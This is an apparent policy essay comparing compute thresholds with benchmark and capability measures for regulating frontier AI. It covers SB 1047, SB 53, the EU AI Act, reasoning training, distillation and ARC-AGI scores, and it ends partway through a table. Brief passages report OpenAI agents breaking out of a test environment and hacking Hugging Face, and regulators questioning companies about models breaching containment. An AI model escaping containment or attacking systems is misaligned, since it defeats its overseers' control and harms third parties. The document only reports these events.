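# Regulating AI by Measured General Capability: Benchmarks, IQ-Style Tests and Their Validity

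## Why AI rules count training compute, and what the count misses

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence reserve their heaviest duties for the developers of a small group of models, identified by a regulatory threshold. Developers of models above the threshold may have to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If a model falls below it, the developer has few or no extra duties. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) set the threshold as an amount of computation. The developer adds up the arithmetic operations used to make the model and compares the total with a number in the statute. The main alternative is to test a model's general ability and base the duties on the result.

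Either kind of line can be drawn in the wrong place. Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a line covering too much burdens fairly harmless models with needless rules, while one covering too little misses models that should be regulated. How often a rule makes these mistakes depends on how closely the quantity it counts tracks the danger lawmakers are worried about.

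### Some terms from measurement

A language model is a computer program that predicts text using numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. In the long first stage of training, called pre-training, a computer feeds the model an enormous body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the second stage, post-training, developers prepare the model for use. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well.

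Regulators can't tell how dangerous a finished model is by inspecting its parameters, so they need a proxy, something they can measure in place of the danger itself. One proxy is training compute. Another is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. People who cite such a score usually care about a construct, the unobserved property that the test is meant to measure, such as scientific reasoning, rather than about those particular questions.

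Measurement specialists judge a proxy by its reliability and its validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that evidence supports a given interpretation and use of that result. For example, two people who count the pages of a doctoral thesis will agree, so the count is reliable. It is a valid basis for estimating the printing bill, but it has almost no validity as a measure of the thesis's quality. Counts of training compute are also fairly reliable, and the dispute over compute thresholds is about which inferences they support.

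A test score depends on both the model and elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and computing effort that a tester uses to bring out what the model can do. The same model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out a long chain of reasoning or run code.

### How the operations add up

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 working at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the total for the training run.

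An outsider who knows nothing about the chips can make a rough estimate from the model instead:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If we keep the tokens at 15 trillion and vary the number of parameters, we can see which model sizes reach the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California.

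| Parameters | Estimated training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | below both lines |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | below both lines |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | above the EU line only |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | above both lines |

One A100 chip running at full speed would take about 53,000 weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed a cluster of 10,000 A100s would need about thirteen weeks. California's threshold is ten times higher. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token. For these models the formula counts only the active parameters, so training a very large model takes less compute than its size suggests.

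The rules differ on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone. Under a recital of the EU Act, the count should be cumulative, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that other models write). California's definition, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. There is no standard method of counting. Heim and Koessler did not think this mattered much in 2024, because the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error amounted to about six months of growth.

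### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, begin their defence of counting training compute with scaling laws, which are experimentally observed relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. More compute gives lower loss, lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability means more harm is possible if someone misuses the model or it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Greater ability also raises risk indirectly, because people use capable models more widely and rely on them more. The relationship weakens at each step from compute to loss to ability to risk, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

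They favour it anyway, largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the total before a run begins, so a regulator can learn about a model before it is trained. Companies that rent out computing power can verify the figure without learning any trade secrets. The total is easy to calculate, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold falls mostly on companies that can afford to comply. They also think the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model.

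Capability tests do badly on most of these points. Heim and Koessler accept that measured capability tracks risk more closely than compute does, but tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and good tests are expensive. They propose using compute as a first filter to decide which models a regulator looks at, then closer examination, including capability evaluations, to decide which safeguards those models need. California's legislature wrote similar preferences into SB 53, which requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets all three conditions, but a benchmark score is hard to apply early.

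The defence depends on the modest claim that models above the compute threshold are generally the ones worth examining. The objections that follow matter to the extent that they weaken this claim, and some weaken it more than others.

### Falling compute per unit of capability

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, through better data, architectures and training procedures. A fixed compute threshold therefore eventually misses models as capable as those it once covered. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* broadly supports SB 53 but objects to its static 10²⁶ threshold for this reason. It puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in just under four and a half years.

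Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher but much less certain. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measures how quickly later models reach a level that the best models have already reached. At a sixtyfold yearly gain, the training compute needed for the same ability would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in under seven months. The person who ran the analysis conceded in the comments that the results span a very wide interval and are sensitive to choices that should not matter much. The figure is best read as a sign that models can catch up far faster than the 16-month rule implies.

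In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The curve alone does not show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency, rather than absolute compute, are a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research.

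Defenders of compute thresholds anticipated this problem and propose moving the threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to revise it regularly, and warned that it might sometimes need to rise. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more small developers cross any given threshold, which makes the rule more burdensome for them and more costly to supervise. Experience might also show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agrees that periodic updates could deal with algorithmic progress in pre-training if that were the only change. In a 2025 article written with staff from Google DeepMind, it argued that a change in how developers make models is the harder problem. Regulators can adjust the threshold for efficiency gains that all models share. But when only some models benefit, models with the same total compute differ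 widely in ability, and no single threshold sorts them correctly.

### Reasoning training

The clearest case of such an uneven gain is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. It is a form of post-training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 was built on or how much compute its training used. Some of the gain also comes from o1 reasoning for longer during the test.

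DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a similar example from a single training run. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 10% at the start of reinforcement learning to 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about one fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

One reason Heim and Koessler gave for leaving post-training out of the count was that it would hardly change the total. In 2024 fine-tuning typically took around 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. A rule that counts only pre-training would then leave out most of the compute. California's definition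 includes reinforcement learning, but it gives every operation the same weight. If an operation spent on reasoning training adds several times as much ability as one spent on pre-training, two models with equal totals can still differ widely in ability.

The effect also appears in Epoch AI's capability index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

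Replacing compute with loss would not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each hold back at a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would keep pace with gains in efficiency, because it would apply to a model however little compute was used to train it. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response from Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A cap on pre-training would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement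 learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

### Effort at the time of use

A reasoning model can use more or less computation on each question, and this computation takes place after training has ended. Caputo (2025) pointed out early, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that governments were writing laws on the assumption that greater ability comes from larger pre-training runs, while major companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

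Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI shows that o3 scores well above its own baseline when it has access to tools, with no further training. Anthropic's Claude Code is software that connects a Claude model to external tools and databases, making it far better at programming than the model alone. Even an accurate count of training compute does not reflect these gains.

However, this is a weaker argument for measuring capability directly than it seems. A benchmark score also depends on the tools and thinking time the tester allows, whereas training compute stays the same when a model is given a search engine. A regulator who replaces compute with test scores would therefore face the same difficulty when deciding how to elicit a model's capabilities.

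### Distillation and borrowed computation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a large "teacher", so much of the student's ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta used the same method to make the smaller models in its Llama 4 family from a larger one called Behemoth. A full count would include the compute used to train the student, to train the teacher and to run the teacher to produce the material. Current policies typically count only the student's training.

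Synthetic data blurs the boundary further. For phi-4, generating the training text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote it. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The EU rule counts such generation, but the American executive order of 2023, no longer in force, did not. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, developers had other models write whole practice environments, including tasks, tools and marking schemes. Reward models, which score the attempts during reinforcement learning, also take computation to build and run, and the existing rules don't count it.

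How much distillation weakens a compute threshold depends on who owns the teacher model. If the same company trained both models, the teacher has probably already exceeded the threshold, and the regulator already knows the company. But a developer that distills someone else's model can gain a lot of capability while truthfully reporting little training compute. This limits Heim and Koessler's claim that cutting compute means accepting a weaker model, because the claim holds for a given architecture and training method, and distillation changes the method.

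### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

For most of this period the debate relied on outside estimates, because companies keep their training compute secret. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that people overestimate the computation behind the company's Claude models. McCandlish said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. McCandlish also argued, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less well than people expect. The LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) records a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. California's SB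 53 counts post-training too, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall below its threshold.

The statement is Anthropic's description of its own products, and it gives no figure for any single model. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, which lends the statement some credibility, though it also advertises Anthropic's efficiency. The statement is consistent with an earlier disclosure. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. By McCandlish's account, most of those released in 2026 still had not crossed the threshold.

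The word "most" allows for exceptions, and these may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that several versions of the mid-range Opus stayed below. If Nesov is right, the threshold still covers the strongest models, in line with Epoch AI's expectation that frontier capabilities would probably keep appearing where compute spending is highest. SB 53 also defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model. A single model above the threshold therefore brings the company under the law, though duties tied to each frontier model would not apply to its smaller releases.

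McCandlish's example of a failure is less persuasive. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish argues that the incident escaped regulation because the rules relied solely on the 10²⁶ line. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That law limits reporting by the kind of incident as well as by the size of the model, so a different compute figure might not have changed the outcome.

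The disclosure also unsettled people who hope to enforce international agreements by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN, who started the thread, worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, repeating it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. Both inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. A statement about "most" models provides little information about that.

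Anthropic wants to keep the count. It described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If it does, any single threshold, however low, will be too lenient for the most efficient developer or too strict for the rest. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider a model's actual abilities and how fast AI is accelerating AI research, as well as the size of the training run.

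## Laws and policies that have tried to use measured performance

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a California bill that would have covered some models based on the benchmark scores they could be expected to achieve. Almost three years later, McCandlish also suggested that regulators look at a model's actual abilities.

### SB 1047's performance test

The bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), is better known as SB 1047. Developers of "covered models" would have had to protect them from theft, build in a way to shut them down and test them for dangerous abilities. The bill covered any model that met one of three conditions:

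- The developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.
- It could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models.
- It fell short on a specific benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability".

The last condition stopped developers from escaping the law through one weak score.

The bill listed no benchmarks and set no passing score. Industry practice and standard-setting bodies were to determine which benchmarks counted, and the score to match was whatever a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve. Nobody could look up that score, because the threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any model that then existed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing. Because the duties began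 before training, a developer planning to use less than 10²⁶ FLOP had to forecast its model's scores and compare them with those of a hypothetical model.

Read literally, the words "in 2024" limited the compute condition to models trained that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the words were left in by mistake during earlier redrafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. But the date was useful in the performance test, which the LessWrong post *thoughts on sb 1047* and commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* both understood as a comparison with what 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve in 2024. That level of ability is fixed, so developers need less compute to reach it as methods improve. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate the Reason Foundation gives, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough after 32 months. Without the date,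 a developer could compare its model with the newest 10²⁶ FLOP model, and the level of ability needed to meet the test would rise every year.

Developers could also use benchmarks to exempt a model from the bill's main duties. Before training, a developer could certify under penalty of perjury that the model would have no hazardous capability. One accepted ground was that it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that either plainly had no such capability or was already covered by another certificate. This standard was stricter than the one for bringing a model under the bill, for which similar scores were enough.

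### What replaced it

Wiener removed the performance test in June 2024. By then it applied to models with "similar or greater performance", and MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared it would eventually cover smaller models. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that he told a town hall meeting, "We're not looking to cover startups." The new definition covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

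Mowshowitz objected that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter. His post cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At the lower price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the bill applied, and each halving of the price would double that amount. Mowshowitz also thought the fears about small developers were misplaced, because a developer whose model was weaker than existing safe ones could point this out and claim the exemption.

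The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed abolishing the exemption too. The California Chamber of Commerce had called it a catch-22, since a developer had to make the safety determination before training a model but could not test the model until it was trained. This overstated the difficulty, because a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it adopted the bill's safeguards first. But the committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing, and it saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a law based on the idea that all large models carry risk.

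Instead of a capability test, the committee wanted a state body to be able to change the compute threshold from 2027. Like Heim and Koessler, it thought the right number might turn out to be lower or higher. The state body could not have changed the $100 million figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no developer ever had to apply the performance test, and whether it would have been workable is still debated. The Chamber's objection is strongest for a model meant to be the best in the world, because its scores are hard to forecast. Forecasting is much easier for a model meant to be clearly weaker than those already on sale.

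### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses capability as the legal criterion and treats compute as evidence of it. The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, which a separate test identifies, on developers of models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks" (paragraph 1(a)), or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (paragraph 1(b)). Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities count as high-impact if they at least match those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

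Under paragraph 2, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Models below that threshold are not presumed to lack them. A distilled model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would still belong in the class if it matched the most capable models, so the Act is better suited to the efficient models that Anthropic described than a pure compute rule would be.

Someone still has to show that the small model matches the leaders, but the Act names no benchmarks, sets no score and has no rule for combining several results. A scoring formula prepared for the EU is meant to fill this gap. The definition is also much narrower than the presumption. Taken literally, a model a few months behind the best ones may not "match" them, yet any model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to do so, including many that are far behind.

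The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, its kinds of input and output, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and how many businesses and individuals use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission could therefore designate a model of moderate ability because it is widely used, even if it had not scored well on any evaluation.

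Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". Possible reasons include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission would make these changes through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that does not require repeating the full legislative process.

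Most of the political pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. A higher threshold would relieve developers of mediocre models that use a lot of compute. It would also exempt efficient models that are as capable as the leaders, unless the Commission used the capability route to keep them in. McCandlish said that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so those models would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities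 if the threshold were raised to that figure.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, reports that the panel's members, appointed in June, had contributed questions to information requests that the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models breaching containment. The panel was also planning its first work on evaluations and on several kinds of risk, and heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions. The article mentions no change to the threshold and no designation of a model based on capability, though a short notice about one meeting might not include either.

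### Definitions relative to the best models

Outside legislation, some definitions of "frontier" AI are based entirely on performance comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar definition for deciding which AI should undergo independent safety audits. It includes any model or system that is at most a year behind the best results across a wide range of general benchmarks. A system means a model together with its tools and other software, so the definition captures some of the gains that training compute doesn't reflect.

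The Brundage definition can be written as a formula. If F(t) is the best score anyone has achieved by time t, a model with score s is frontier when

s ≥ F(t − 1 year)

Suppose the best model today scores 160 on a capability index, and the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, the recent pace on Epoch AI's index. The cut-off is then 146, and in a year it will be 160. If the top score had risen by only 6 points a year, the cut-off would be 154 and fewer models would qualify. If progress stopped, the cut-off would be 160 and only models level with the best would qualify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and an acceleration would leave many, even though the systems themselves had not changed.

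A model also leaves the category as it ages, even if it is just as dangerous as before. This may be acceptable for audits, where the reason to focus on the newest systems is that people understand them least. It is harder to accept in a law meant to prevent a specific harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues also note that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field yet do badly on general benchmarks, and they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They prefer capability to compute or spending because it is more directly related to risk. But they concede that the cruder measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why legislators choose them.

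California's SB 53 uses training compute and company revenue as its thresholds. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue measures the company's ability to pay for compliance, not any property of the model. Late amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, leaving only yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027.

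New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. It also uses a 10²⁶ threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Three hypothetical models show how much these definitions differ, assuming that the best current model easily beats anything that 10²⁶ FLOP could produce in 2024 and that SB 1047's performance test uses 2024 as its reference year.

| Model | SB 1047 before June 2024 | SB 1047 after June 2024 | EU AI Act | Brundage and colleagues | SB 53 |
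|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $140 million, two years behind the best | covered | covered | covered by presumption | not frontier | covered |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $60 million, six months behind | covered | not covered | covered by presumption | frontier | covered |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $4 million, level with the best | covered | not covered | covered if someone shows its capabilities | frontier | not covered |

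SB 53 still relies on judgements about capability after a model has crossed the threshold. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law lets developers choose the tests and scores.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce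 Department would periodically assess the companies and their frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Their tests would probably include benchmarks, but the government could not block a model based on a general score alone, because the bill requires a risk of specific harm.

The bill probably uses compute to determine which models it covers. An Anthropic spokesperson said that it represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework. Since June, Anthropic has promoted that framework and recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The wording could still change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after protests from AI safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The objections were mainly about the power to block models. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first'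 approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### A threshold for the rate of progress

AI companies' own safety policies rely on capability more than the laws do, but they usually consider one danger at a time. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk covers a model that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose putting the different companies' misuse thresholds on a common scale of expected harm. For each kind of attack they multiply three quantities:

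expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They compare the result with and without AI assistance. They use benchmark scores as evidence of what a model adds, such as how far it gets through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The values in their cyber estimate are illustrative and partly their own assumptions, and they found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons.

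Automated AI research does not fit this formula, because it could worsen many different risks and has no attack of its own to model. Anthropic's policy therefore has a threshold tied to how fast the aggregate capabilities of AI models are advancing. Anterola and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for all companies: quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. If models gained 10 points a year on some index during the baseline period and then gained 10 points in six months, the rate would have doubled. Changing the index's units would not affect that ratio, but the ratio is meaningful only if 10 points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as 10 points lower down.

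METR made a comparison of this kind with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on November 5, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

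Anthropic said it based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its threshold applies whether the acceleration is observed or expected, and the announcement did not rest on METR's measurement. A threshold that allows forecasts can take effect before a dangerous model exists, unlike one based on a benchmark score. But outsiders can do little to check the forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anterola and colleagues had warned in July that third parties struggle to verify thresholds that depend on a company's internal tests, and verification is harder still when the company is predicting the results.

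## What general intelligence means when the subject is a machine

SB 1047 would have covered some models based on their "otherwise similar general capability", but the bill never defined general capability, and researchers disagree about what it is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) have argued about the term largely without consulting psychology, which already had a definition. Different definitions can rank the same models differently. If a law uses "general capability" without defining it, whoever designs the test will choose the definition.

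### Success in every computable environment

The most abstract definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

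The mathematical version adds up the agent's success over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. Formally, π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
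- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some agreed computer.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program.

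Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because the set E is infinite and no algorithm can find K for every environment. To show that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure only "asymptotically computable" and acknowledges that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

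A regulator who adopted this definition would test models in a large sample of simulated environments, most of them simple. Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simplicity by Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on many environments but rejects that justification. The weighting is also awkward for a regulator because a coin game has a very short program, while a hospital or a power grid, where an AI could do serious harm, has a very long one and would count for almost nothing. The idea is more useful as a theoretical limit, which is how Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it in *From AGI to ASI*. Their Google DeepMind report, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats universal AI as the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

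### Learning new skills from little experience

François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it with training data or build it in by hand. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

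Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has encountered before. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it then learns from. If two systems start with the same knowledge, and one masters a game after ten rounds while the other needs a million, the first is more intelligent.

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

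The best models score close to the maximum on all three tests. The table combines the official results that ARC Prize listed up to November 20, 2026 with scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December from a standard set-up.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, official listing | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
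| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

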